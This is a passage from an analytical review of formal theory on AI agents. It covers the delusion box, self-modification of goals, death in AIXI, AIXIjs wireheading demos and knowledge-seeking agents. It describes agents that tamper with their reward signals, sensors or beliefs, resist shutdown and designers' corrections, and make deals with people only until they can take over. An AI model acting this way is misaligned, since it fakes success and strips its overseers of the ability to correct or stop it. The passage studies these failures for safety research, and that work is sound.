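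The value this agent places on safety depends on its discounting. Suppose a win halves in value with each step of delay, the agent needs three steps to fake one, and at each step there is a 20 per cent chance that something overwrites its code. It survives all three steps with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, so faking the win at once is worth 0.51/8, or 0.064. If it first spends two steps reaching a safe place, the win is certain but worth only 1/32, or 0.031, so the agent takes the risk. If the chance of being overwritten is 50 per cent per step, faking the win at once is worth only 0.016, and the agent hides first. The agent has no reason to survive after it succeeds, so the term "survival agent" describes it poorly.

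The prediction-seeking agent has a lasting reason to survive. Ring and Orseau give it a different simpleton, which passes the real observations through the box unchanged. If this simpleton takes over, observations are no longer easy to predict and errors begin. But the agent needs real observations to anticipate the takeover, and each of these may also cause an error. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent would find the box very appealing.

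The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. An agent that looked at the world every hundredth step would lose at most 1 per cent of its utility to prediction errors. The threat is also limited in a deterministic world. A good predictor makes about 1,000 errors in a 1,000-bit environment, which is only 0.1 per cent of the available utility over a million steps. The agent has a much stronger reason to protect its code in an environment with real randomness.

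Statement 7 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent, because staying intact does not by itself give it new knowledge.

### Changing one's own goal

An agent that can rewrite its code might also give up its goal voluntarily. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the companion to the delusion box paper, studies a milder case in which the environment can read the agent's code but not change it.

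The companion paper introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which tests whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than it could get any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. A utility-maximising agent accepts a genuine offer. If it mistakes a false offer for a genuine one, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

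*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses changes of goal more generally. In its model, each action includes a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. For example, a chess-playing agent that enters its moves through a text interface discovers that, because of a bug, a certain command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

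Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent. In each case, the value is the expected utility of the next step plus γ times the value of what follows, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agents differ in two respects:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
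- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function and assumes that it will go on following its current policy, whatever changes it makes.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that a change will affect how it acts.

For example, let γ be 0.99, so a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Suppose good chess averages 0.5 per step under the original utility function. Suppose also that an agent whose utility is always 1 plays carelessly and would average 0.1 under the original function.

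| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it to a constant 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | 50 | 10 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. No policy can give a hedonistic agent a value above 1/(1 − γ), and the agent reaches that maximum by changing its utility function to a constant 1. It may then care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, or not even about that. An ignorant agent has no desire to change itself but may do so by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

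A realistic agent makes only harmless changes to its code. If a new policy would act worse by the original utility function after even one possible percept, adopting it would lower the expected value of the present action, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. A realistic agent can still install faster code that behaves the same way, which the survival agent would refuse.

A realistic agent may still wirehead. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out the chess player altering the chess program so that it reports high rewards. Ring and Orseau's mortal agents are also realistic in this sense, since they score the future with their current utility function and expect the new code to choose their actions. A realistic reward learner keeps the goal of receiving reward and can use the delusion box to achieve it, so it has a reason to protect both the box and its own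 code.

The theorem also assumes that percepts do not depend on the changes an agent makes to itself. This rules out the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment reads the agent's code and rewards the agent for changing it. A realistic agent would accept that offer, because the reward counts as utility by its current standard. The guarantee therefore fails if someone can reward the agent for changing its goal.

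Another assumption is that the agent knows what its modifications will do. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that must prove a modification acceptable before making it. A method of reasoning about successors that is too powerful can become inconsistent and lead such an agent to make obviously bad changes, while one that is too weak prevents it from making even obviously good ones.

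Keeping a goal is useful only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers intended its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

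### Death as the end of percepts

In Statement 6, an agent that loses its code gets a reward of 0 from then on. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) derives the same value from a different definition, in which an agent dies when it stops receiving percepts.

AIXI can represent this kind of death without any concept of itself. Some programs in its mixture stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. If AIXI gives one percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and all others 0, that estimate is 0.1. Percepts that never arrive add nothing to the expected reward, so AIXI values death the same as a reward of 0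 forever.

Whether that is bad depends on the scale of the rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and another action offers some reward. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks certain death when it can. Ordinarily, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change what an agent does, but here the value of death stays at 0 while the values of other outcomes change. The chess player that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss would prefer death if it expected to lose more games than it won.

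The same change of scale undermines Statement 6. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the best reward the delusion box can supply is 0, which is also the value of death. The agent would be indifferent between deluding itself forever and dying. A reward learner's motive to survive therefore depends partly on the reward range its designers chose.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent receiving them might destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers. A delusion box would also weaken the safeguard, because the agent could get a reward of 0 by tampering instead of destroying itself.

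An agent that has to learn about danger also faces the problem that it can learn only while it is alive. Suppose AIXI considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one there is no danger, and under the other it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, but they otherwise predict the same percepts. The probability of surviving 20 steps under the dangerous hypothesis is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If AIXI survives them, its belief in that hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. Only its death could count as evidence for the dangerous hypothesis. Martin and colleagues prove that in a computable environment AIXI's estimate of the danger on its actual path tends to 0, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, are deadly, because it never tries them and so never gets evidence that they are safe.

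This result counts against Ring and Orseau's expectation that a reinforcement learner that must learn its environment will eventually behave like a survival agent. The version that already knows its environment guards against a constant danger for as long as it lasts, while AIXI may become careless after a run of good luck. The problem is smaller when death is temporary, because a restored agent can see from its history that its code was missing.

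Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the shortfall in AIXI's probabilities represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and think it is just as natural to treat the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. Their objection does not affect the point about reward scales when death does bring a reward of 0.

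### From tampering to self-preservation

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* applies similar reasoning to AI systems trained with rewards. The threat there is an operator who can switch the system off, rather than a simpleton.

Such a system's reward is a number in a computer's memory. A capable agent might work out that each of its past successes led to a high number in that location, and could then reasonably conclude that writing a high number there directly would bring success at every future task. The paper compares the agent to a trained bear that grows up and realises it can take the fish from its trainer's hands.

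The false reward lasts only while the computer runs and nobody intervenes, so the agent's best plan includes preventing a shutdown. The paper concludes that the mere possibility of tampering later gives the agent a reason to preserve itself now.

This conclusion resembles Statement 6 but does not need the condition that only two programs are possible. It has other requirements:

- After training, the agent still tries to maximise the reward that its training led it to expect.
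- Its actions can reach the memory that holds the reward.
- It understands computers and machine learning well enough to predict that tampering will work, even if it has never tried it.
- It has the means to carry out its plan and looks far enough ahead for the plan to pay off.

The paper relies on a formal argument that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published in 2022 for its claim that tampering is then optimal. The conclusion also requires that being switched off is worth less to the agent than continued tampering. That holds if the false reward is positive and shutdown brings 0, but not if the highest possible reward is 0. An agent that plans only 100 steps ahead also gains nothing from taking control if doing so needs 1,000 steps, and the paper mentions short planning horizons as one way to limit dangerous plans.

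An agent may have reason to preserve itself even without tampering. The paper also argues that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and an honest chess player would lose future wins if someone switched it off. Tampering increases the reward an agent could lose. At an average reward of 0.02 per step, an honest player would lose 20 over 1,000 missed steps, while a player whose reward is stuck at 1 would lose 1,000.

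An agent motivated to survive would not necessarily attack people. Ring and Orseau also list hiding and negotiating as ways to reach safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that an AI too weak to defeat people might make a mutually beneficial deal with them, but predicts that the deal would last only until the AI could take over.

The argument about shutdown applies to AIXI better than the argument about reprogramming does. The environment cannot change AIXI's program, so Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI can therefore predict that its percepts will end, but not that a different program will start making its choices. At most, it could learn that its commands stop having an effect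 after certain events. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, AIXI is an ignorant agent, and Ring and Orseau had to change its value formula before they could argue for Statement 6.

Placing AIXI fully inside its world is difficult. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, the agent's predictions can fail even in a world that returns each action as the next percept. It is unknown whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure.

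Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went further and removed the external oracle, so that the environment computes the agent and limits its time and memory. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. They prefer a 2015 version of AIXI whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. But that version still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own code.

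## Browser demonstrations with approximations of AIXI

No computer can run AIXI or the agents that Ring and Orseau compared with it, but a laptop can run much smaller versions in smaller worlds. The program AIXIjs does this in a web browser. John Aslanides built it for his 2016 master's thesis, which was supervised by Hutter and Jan Leike and published in 2017. One of its demonstrations gives a reward learner the chance to wirehead. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) adapts that demonstration to other kinds of tampering.

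### A short list of worlds

AIXI weighs every program that might be its environment, which no algorithm can do in finite time. It also considers every sequence of actions and percepts until the end of its life. An algorithm could do that, but the number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable. With 5 possible actions and 10 possible percepts at each step, there are more than 15 billion sequences six steps long.

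In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI, an approximation that avoids both problems. It learns with context tree weighting, a method from data compression that predicts the next input from the most recent ones. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of working through all of them. AIXIjs plans the same way, but Aslanides decided against context tree weighting because it would learn even a small world too slowly for a demonstration.

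Instead, AIXIjs gives the agent a short list of candidate worlds. Each candidate ν assigns a probability ν(e) to the next percept e and has a weight w(ν), which is the agent's degree of belief in it. The agent predicts with the weighted average of the candidates:

ξ(e) = Σ(ν) w(ν) · ν(e)

When a percept arrives, the agent updates every weight by Bayes' rule:

w(ν) ← w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e)

A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. A single wrong prediction eliminates any of AIXI's programs, but these candidates can include chance events, so their weights may shrink without reaching zero.

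The usual world is a 10 × 10 grid, and the agent starts in the top left corner. Some squares are walls, and one contains a reward dispenser. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is, and it observes which of the four squares around it are walls. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −5. Each step the agent is on the dispenser, it receives 100 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. The dispenser looks like an empty square, so the agent can recognise it only by its rewards.

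The list contains one candidate for each square where the dispenser could be. The candidates are otherwise identical, so the agent knows the layout and the rules from the start. Suppose there are 50 possible squares, each with a weight of 2 per cent. If the agent spends one step on a square and gets no payout, its belief that the dispenser is there falls to about 0.5 per cent. A single payout identifies the dispenser's square, because a payout there has zero probability under every other candidate.

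### Planning by sampling

The planning method is called ρUCT. It belongs to a family of methods known as Monte Carlo tree search, which estimate the value of each action by playing out many imagined futures. To choose one real action, the agent repeats these steps several hundred times:

1. It copies its model of the world, including its current beliefs.
2. It picks an action and draws a percept at random from the model's predictions. It then updates the copied beliefs as if the percept were real.
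3. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not yet sampled. From there, a simple default policy chooses the remaining actions up to the planning horizon.
4. It adds up the rewards and uses the total to update the average value of every action along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. Updating beliefs during the search matters because a good planner should foresee that it will learn as it acts. An agent that kept its beliefs fixed during the search would value checking a square for the dispenser only for the immediate chance of a reward.

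The search would waste most of its samples if it chose every imagined action at random. It would miss good plans if it always chose the action that had done best so far. In a situation h where it has tried every action at least once, ρUCT picks the action a with the highest value of:

V(ha) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha))

V(ha) is the average total reward after taking a. Dividing it by m(β − α), where m is the horizon and β and α are the highest and lowest possible rewards, puts it on a standard scale. T(h) is the number of times the search has visited h, and T(ha) is the number of times it has tried a there. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its size.

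For example, suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a situation 100 times. An action it has tried 80 times gets a bonus of 0.24, and one it has tried 5 times gets 0.96. The search will try the second action next unless its scaled average is at least 0.72 lower than the first's.

Aslanides's usual settings are a horizon of 6 steps, 600 samples per decision and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A run of 200 steps takes about ten seconds on a desktop computer. The agent wanders almost at random with very few samples, and its choices approach the best ones for its model and horizon as the number of samples increases. Aslanides considers 400 samples a realistic minimum for an agent that already knows its world, and an agent that has to learn needs more.

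### The blue tile

The wireheading demonstration adds a blue tile to the grid. Once the agent steps on it, every reward becomes the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely, about 9 × 10^15. At first the agent looks for the dispenser as usual. When the blue tile comes within the agent's six-step horizon, the agent abandons the search, goes straight to the tile and does nothing useful afterwards.

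The agent chooses the tile because the expected reward is much higher. Suppose the tile is six steps away and the false rewards start on arrival. The agent loses 5 in reward on the way, then receives about 9 × 10^15. Without the tile, it would do best if it were already on the dispenser, where it would average 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 1 = 74.75 per step, or 448.5 over six steps. The agent would choose the tile even if it assigned only a one in 10 trillion chance to the tile working.

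This is a far stronger temptation than the delusion box, which can only supply rewards within the range the agent already knows. A fairer comparison would fix the reward at 100, the most the dispenser ever pays. Let the agent stand on the dispenser with the blue tile d steps away. If it leaves, it pays for d − 1 moves and then collects 100 at each remaining step of its horizon. Ignoring the discount, leaving is better if:

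100 · (m − d + 1) − (d − 1) > 74.75 · m

This simplifies to m > 4(d − 1). With a horizon of 6, the agent would leave the dispenser only for a tile one or two steps away. To leave for a tile six steps away, it would need a horizon of more than 20.

The agent in the demonstration has not found the dispenser, however, so it has much less to give up. With 50 squares still to check, six steps of searching are worth less than 32, even if the agent could recognise the dispenser immediately. One false reward of 100 after a six-step walk is worth 95. Early in the search, the agent would therefore turn towards the tile even if the tile gave no more reward than the dispenser, so the behaviour does not depend on the false reward being enormous.

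After the agent has stepped on the tile, all plans have the same value, even those that run into walls. AIXIjs breaks ties at random, so the agent should wander. It doesn't become the kind of survival agent Ring and Orseau described, because nothing in the grid can restore the true reward or change the agent's code.

The evidence for this is a picture of the grid before and after the agent reaches the tile. Aslanides averages most of the other experiments over 50 runs but gives no statistics for this one, so it is unclear how often the agent finds the tile or how long it takes. In another experiment with the same software, the reward learner collected less reward than two agents that were not trying to collect any, and Aslanides could not explain why or rule out a bug.

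### What the agent knows about the tile

Aslanides does not state whether the agent knows in advance what the blue tile does, but the design implies that the agent knows. All the candidate worlds share the true layout and rules and differ only in the position of the dispenser. The agent also heads for the tile as soon as its planner can reach it, before it could have learned the effect by experience. Majha and colleagues, who worked with the same code, confirm that the agent starts out knowing every square except the dispenser's.

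The demonstration therefore corresponds to Ring and Orseau's case in which P(DB), the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, is already 1. It shows that a planner will use a known opportunity to tamper, which follows almost directly from the arithmetic, but it does not show an agent discovering one. AIXIjs also has a more flexible model, in which the agent learns the layout as it explores. That model includes only empty squares, walls, dispensers and traps, so an agent using it could not represent a tile that alters its own sensors.

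A separate AIXIjs demonstration uses a dogmatic prior like Leike and Hutter's. The agent assigns a high probability to the neighbouring squares being traps, where it would receive a reward of −5 at every step forever. Waiting gives a reward of −1 per step, so the agent stays in its corner and never learns that there are no traps.

The same belief would not keep the agent away from the blue tile. Suppose the tile is within the agent's horizon, but beyond a square that the agent is 99 per cent sure is a trap. Over six steps, stepping out risks a loss of 30, while waiting loses 6, but the 1 per cent chance that the square is safe adds about 9 × 10^13 to the expected reward of stepping out. Leike and Hutter's result assumes that rewards have a fixed upper limit. If tampering can exceed that limit, no fixed level of confidence that the square is a trap is sure to deter the agent.

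The effect of such a large reward on the planner also depends on the range of possible rewards, because ρUCT divides by that range. A reward learner in AIXIjs is given the lower and upper bounds on reward, α and β, but Aslanides does not say which β this demonstration uses. If β is 100, ordinary plans have scaled values of at most about 1, while a plan that reaches the tile has a scaled value above 10^13. The exploration bonus is too small to offset that difference, so after the first success the search spends almost all its remaining samples on the same route. If β is 9 × 10^15, the scaled values of ordinary plans are almost identical, so the search depends almost entirely on the bonus and spreads its samples evenly until one of them reaches the tile.

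The agent would probably make the same final decision with either value of β, since it compares unscaled averages when it picks its real action. If just one of 600 samples reaches the tile, the average for that first move is at least 1.5 × 10^13. β mainly affects how well the agent searches for the dispenser beforehand. With the larger β, it would plan that search less efficiently, which would make the blue tile look even better by comparison.

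### Six places to tamper

The blue tile changes only the reward signal. Majha and colleagues wanted to map the other parts of an agent that its actions might affect. They consider AIXI to be entirely outside its world, and they describe a partially embedded agent, which is still mostly outside but has some parts inside.

They draw these parts as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one part to another means that the first affects the second. The designers intend the agent's actions to affect only the state of the world. Any arrow from an action to one of the agent's own parts is an opportunity to tamper. There are six such parts, which the table illustrates with a chess player:

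| Part | Example of tampering | When it can raise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Fix the reward sensor at 1 | Always |
| Reward function | Rewrite the scoring rule so that every position earns 1 | Always |
| Observation | Replace the camera image with a picture of a won game | If the reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Reprogram the camera to show every position as a won game | If the reward depends on observations |
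| Belief | Store the belief that the game is won | If the reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update | Rewrite the reasoning code to treat everything as evidence of a win | If the reward depends on beliefs |

The last column follows from the arrows. An agent that maximises reward gains from changing a part only if that part affects the reward. If the reward comes directly from the state of the world, as in many textbook models, the agent gets no extra reward from a false picture of the board. Majha and colleagues argue that real rewards always depend on some observation of the state, so the agent has a reason to falsify what it observes.

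A reward learner that rewrites its reward function still values the numbers it receives. The function only produces those numbers, so rewriting it is much like altering the sensor, and is not the change of goal that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent refuses.

An agent whose reward comes directly from the state has no reason to make its observations less accurate, but it can have a reason to make them more accurate, because it chooses its actions based on what it has observed and those actions affect its later rewards. For example, a chess-playing agent with a blurred camera would win more games if it cleaned the lens. Majha and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that such an agent has no incentive to change its observations.

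### Tampering with beliefs

The diagram includes beliefs because they seemed to offer a way to avoid wireheading. A cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. Hibbard had proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. A robot rewarded for believing the room is clean gains nothing by closing its eyes if it reasons sensibly, because it won't conclude from darkness that the dirt has gone.

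But a belief also must be stored somewhere. If the robot can inspect and edit its own memory, it can overwrite its belief about the room with whichever belief earns the most reward. It could also replace the code that forms its beliefs, so that any observation convinces it that the room is spotless. The belief would then still come from the reasoning code, unlike a belief edited directly in memory, but the code would corrupt it.

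Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether a perfect Bayesian reasoner, whose beliefs are fixed by its evidence and prior, has the opportunity to believe what it likes. It seems that it still could, because Bayes' rule determines what the robot should believe but cannot stop a robot arm or a line of code from altering a memory location. A robot that reasons perfectly would correctly predict that the edit will bring it a high reward.

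The robot's choice depends on how it judges the edit beforehand. If it counts future rewards, and those rewards depend on its future beliefs, the edit looks excellent, but if it uses its current beliefs to predict whether the room will be clean, it sees no benefit in the edit. A diagram that shows only which parts affect the reward cannot distinguish these two robots, because it omits how each one evaluates its plans.

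A robot that has falsely convinced itself that everything is fine may also no longer recognise a threat to its memory, a danger that a false reward signal does not create. The robot would then be in much the same position as Ring and Orseau's blinded prediction-seeking agent. Nobody has tested this in AIXIjs, since Majha and colleagues did not simulate either kind of belief tampering.

### Four tiles and weak planners

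Majha and colleagues ran four versions of the blue tile on grids of 7 to 20 squares a side, one for each of the first four parts in the table:

- The original tile replaces the reward signal with the maximum.
- A second tile changes the reward function so that every state earns the maximum.
- A third replaces the agent's observations, so that it seems to be surrounded by dispensers that always pay.
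- A fourth changes the observation function so that every square looks as if it contains such a dispenser.

In each case the agent chose to wirehead, as expected from the diagrams. The four results are not fully independent, because each tile leads to consistently high reward and a planner that compares only total rewards has no basis for distinguishing between the routes. The experiments confirm that the software behaves as intended and that tampering at any of these points can increase the agent's reward. They do not show which kind of tampering an agent would prefer or find most easily.

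The size of the false reward may also differ between the tiles. Majha and colleagues give a reward of about 10^16 for the original tile, but describe the false observations as reliable dispensers. If those dispensers give the ordinary reward of 100, the third and fourth tiles are much less tempting. An agent that had already found the real dispenser would then usually stay there, unless the tile was very close or the agent's horizon was long.

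The agents did not always notice the opportunity to wirehead. Majha and colleagues attribute this to limited computing power and report that the agents wireheaded consistently once the planning horizon was long enough. They do not say how often the weaker planners missed the opportunity or how many samples the stronger ones used.

A rough calculation shows why a weak planner might miss the tile even when it is within the horizon. There are 5^6, or 15,625, sequences of six actions, and only one of them reaches the end of a six-step corridor. If the planner sampled sequences at random, 600 samples would have about a 4 per cent chance of including the right one. If the tile were in open space, three squares across and three down from the agent, 20 sequences would reach it and the chance would be about 54 per cent. If the tile were at the end of a three-step corridor, the chance would be more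 than 99 per cent.

The real planner favours branches that have already given high rewards and reuses part of its earlier search, so its sampling is not purely random. But no reward guides it towards the blue tile until a sample reaches the tile, so whether it first finds the tile depends largely on luck. After that, the reward is so large that the planner will almost certainly head for the tile. A weak planner may therefore seem to avoid wireheading at one moment and wirehead the next, even though its values have not changed.

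A longer horizon helps only up to a point. It brings more distant tiles within range and gives the agent more steps to collect the false reward, but it also multiplies the number of action sequences it must search. Only one in 244 million sequences reaches the end of a 12-step corridor. Aslanides also found that increasing the horizon alone did little for an agent's ordinary performance, because a longer plan needs exponentially more samples. Majha and colleagues' result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the tiles were and how much search the agents could do.

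*AI Risk Demos*, a web page that collects ideas for demonstrations like these, suggests using the effect deliberately. A program would usually find a good strategy with a moderate search of perhaps 1,000 samples, but a harmful one with 10,000. Viewers could watch the search tree grow until it reached the harmful branch. This is a proposal, not an experimental result, but AIXIjs already has the necessary parts. A useful version would keep the grid and the tile fixed, vary the number of samples, and count how often the agent tampered.

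### When is an agent vulnerable?

Majha and colleagues also try to define wireheading by behaviour, so that the definition applies to any agent. They call an agent dualistic if its actions can directly affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if they can also affect at least one of its own parts. For an environment q, let D(q) be the set of policies of the dualistic agent and P(q) that of the partially embedded agent. An environment is non-simple if neither set contains every possible policy.

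A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if P(q) differs from D(q) in every non-simple environment. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets share no policy in any such environment. Majha and colleagues say that a strongly vulnerable agent always wireheads, while a vulnerable one may do so only sometimes. They do not yet know how to tell the two kinds of agent apart reliably.

The definition is ambiguous, because an agent's policies could be those it can follow or those it would choose. Under the first reading, an agent could count as vulnerable just because it has access to its sensors, even if it would never tamper with them. The second reading fits better, because Majha and colleagues describe vulnerable agents as ones that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic agents.

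On that reading, the definition wrongly excludes the paper's main example. In a grid where walls completely enclose the blue tile, the embedded agent cannot reach it, so it looks for the dispenser exactly as a dualistic agent would, and P(q) equals D(q). The environment is still non-simple, because many other policies are possible, such as standing in a corner forever. Since the embedded agent does not differ from the dualistic one in every non-simple environment, it does not count as wirehead-vulnerable, although it would run straight to the tile if someone removed a wall. Requiring a difference in at least one environment, instead of all of them, would fix this.

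It is also unclear where the world ends and the agent's parts begin. Majha and colleagues say that an agent that acts only on the state of the world does not wirehead, but admit the line between state and observation is hard to draw. Suppose the chess player hangs a photograph of a won game in front of its camera. The photograph is an object in the world, and the camera reports it accurately. If the photograph belongs to the state, the player has not wireheaded, yet the effect is the same as if it had reprogrammed the camera. The same difficulty affects their classification of AIXI as dualistic, because AIXI's reward sensor can be part of the environment, where the agent's actions can reach it.

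The definition can also be too broad, and Majha and colleagues acknowledge that it may count some useful corrections as wireheading. Suppose the chess player's camera often mistakes bishops for pawns, and the player adjusts the camera software to identify the pieces correctly. It has changed its observation function, and it now plays differently from an agent that could not make this change. Under the definition, this is wireheading, even though the player's designers would be pleased and its reward still depends on winning real games.

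They think an agent is less likely to correct a mistake in its reward function than one in its observations, because a higher reward under the existing function gives it no reason to want a better one. Better observations can help it achieve whatever goal it already has. But repairs and tampering can require the same access. An agent that can recalibrate its camera may also be able to make the camera show a win. Majha and colleagues note that denying an agent this access would make it more predictable but less able to improve itself.

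## Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by learning about its environment. Ring and Orseau argue that it is the only one of their four agents "to behave as designed" when it has a delusion box. The agent can use the box to produce any observation it chooses, but it learns nothing from an observation it wrote itself.

### Knowledge as utility

The agent's utility for a history h is:

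u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that agree with h. Each observation removes the weight of the programs that predicted something else, so ρ(h) shrinks and the utility rises towards 0. It never reaches 0 because the program for the true environment always remains. The horizon function counts only the utility exactly m steps ahead, so the agent tries to know as much as possible by then, and the order in which it learns doesn't matter.

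Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks its opponent is one of eight programs, each with a weight of 1/8. An opening that all eight would answer the same way leaves ρ(h) at 1, while an opening that each would answer differently brings ρ(h) down to 1/8 after a single reply. If the agent looks one move ahead, it will choose the opening that draws different replies, even if that opening is terrible.

### Why the box is no use

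Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the delusion box. Suppose the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/16 and the true one has a weight of 2^(−1,000). An agent that programs its box to show an endless run of zeros can learn only that it has a box, because every environment with a working box would show it the same zeros. Its utility can never rise above −1/16. If it leaves the box alone and investigates the inner environment, it can keep ruling out possible environments until its utility is close to −2^(−1,000).

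A more elaborate program would not help. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake, though he was not sure.

The box's output is at best as informative about the inner environment as the original observation, because a program can turn two different observations into the same one but cannot turn one into two. Some programs lose no information, such as one that inverts the colours of the chessboard. An agent could run that program at every step without giving up any knowledge, so Statement 4 is slightly too strong as worded. The argument supports the narrower claim that the agent will not keep using the box in ways that hide the inner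 environment. The agent may still try the box now and then to find out how it works.

The statement also concerns only the version of the agent that already knows its environment. This agent predicts the results of its actions from the true environment, but Ring and Orseau still calculate its utility from the original prior. It therefore chooses the experiments that would most quickly inform an agent starting from that prior. An agent that has to learn its environment doesn't know which experiments those are, and Ring and Orseau say only that they expect it to behave similarly.

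*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) gives better support for that expectation than anyone has given for AIXI. Orseau proves that, for a class of horizon functions, the learning agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that the value of its actions eventually approaches the best possible value. The result covers deterministic computable environments, including a deterministic world with a delusion box.

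Unlimited computing power matters here too, because a real machine with limited computing power could give the box a short program whose output looks random to anything that cannot reproduce the calculation. The output would then surprise the machine at every step, and it might mistake that surprise for learning.

### Staying alive in order to learn

When the environment can overwrite the agent's code, the knowledge-seeking agent has to protect itself, because a simpleton in its place would not choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the agent "somewhat more timorous", but they also state that it doesn't reduce to a survival agent (Statement 7).

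The argument uses a simpler variant, a surprise-seeking agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. If a simpleton replaces this agent, its input becomes a predictable 0, so a surprise proves that the code is intact. But an agent with intact code may never be surprised, for example if it is safe in a locked, empty room. A survival agent would stay there, while a surprise-seeking agent would have a reason to leave and accept some danger.

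The difference nearly disappears if the room contains a source of noise, such as a screen that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at each step. The surprise seeker then guesses wrong 99.9 per cent of the time for as long as its code is intact, so its utility is almost the same as a survival agent's. This gives it a strong reason to protect itself and the screen, and little reason to leave the room.

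### Noise and uncertainty

Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent has the same weakness. It works only in deterministic worlds. In others it may mistake noise for information and, for example, watch the static on a detuned television forever.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trace the problem to the way the agent predicts. The probability it gives a percept, ξ(e), is the weighted average of the percept's probabilities ν(e) in its candidate worlds. If every candidate is deterministic, ν(e) is always 0 or 1. A value of ξ(e) between 0 and 1 can then come only from uncertainty about which candidate is true, which the agent can reduce by observing. In a noisy world, however, ξ(e) can be low even if the agent knows exactly how the world works.

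Researchers have defined three knowledge-seeking agents that treat noise differently. In the table, Ent(w) is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, −Σ(ν) w(ν) · log₂ w(ν), which measures its uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when it considers two candidates equally likely. The last two columns compare the 1,024-pattern screen, which the agent knows to be random, with a closed door. The agent thinks the room behind the door is equally likely to be red or blue.

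| Agent | Utility of percept e | Expected utility of watching the screen | Expected utility of opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) | −0.001 | −0.5 |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(e) | 10 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Ent(w) before e, minus Ent(w) after e | 0 | 1 |

The Square and Shannon agents both watch the screen, and the Kullback-Leibler agent opens the door. Once the door is open, none of them can learn anything more from it, but for the Square and Shannon agents the screen is as attractive as ever. Ring and Orseau's agent has the same fault as the Square agent, because each new pattern makes the whole history 1,024 times less probable. (The introductory web page by Aslanides leaves out the minus sign in the Shannon formula and reverses the Kullback-Leibler one. As printed there, the formulas describe agents that avoid learning.)

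The Kullback-Leibler agent takes its name from a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its expected utility is the average divergence between each candidate's predictions and the mixture, weighted by the agent's beliefs:

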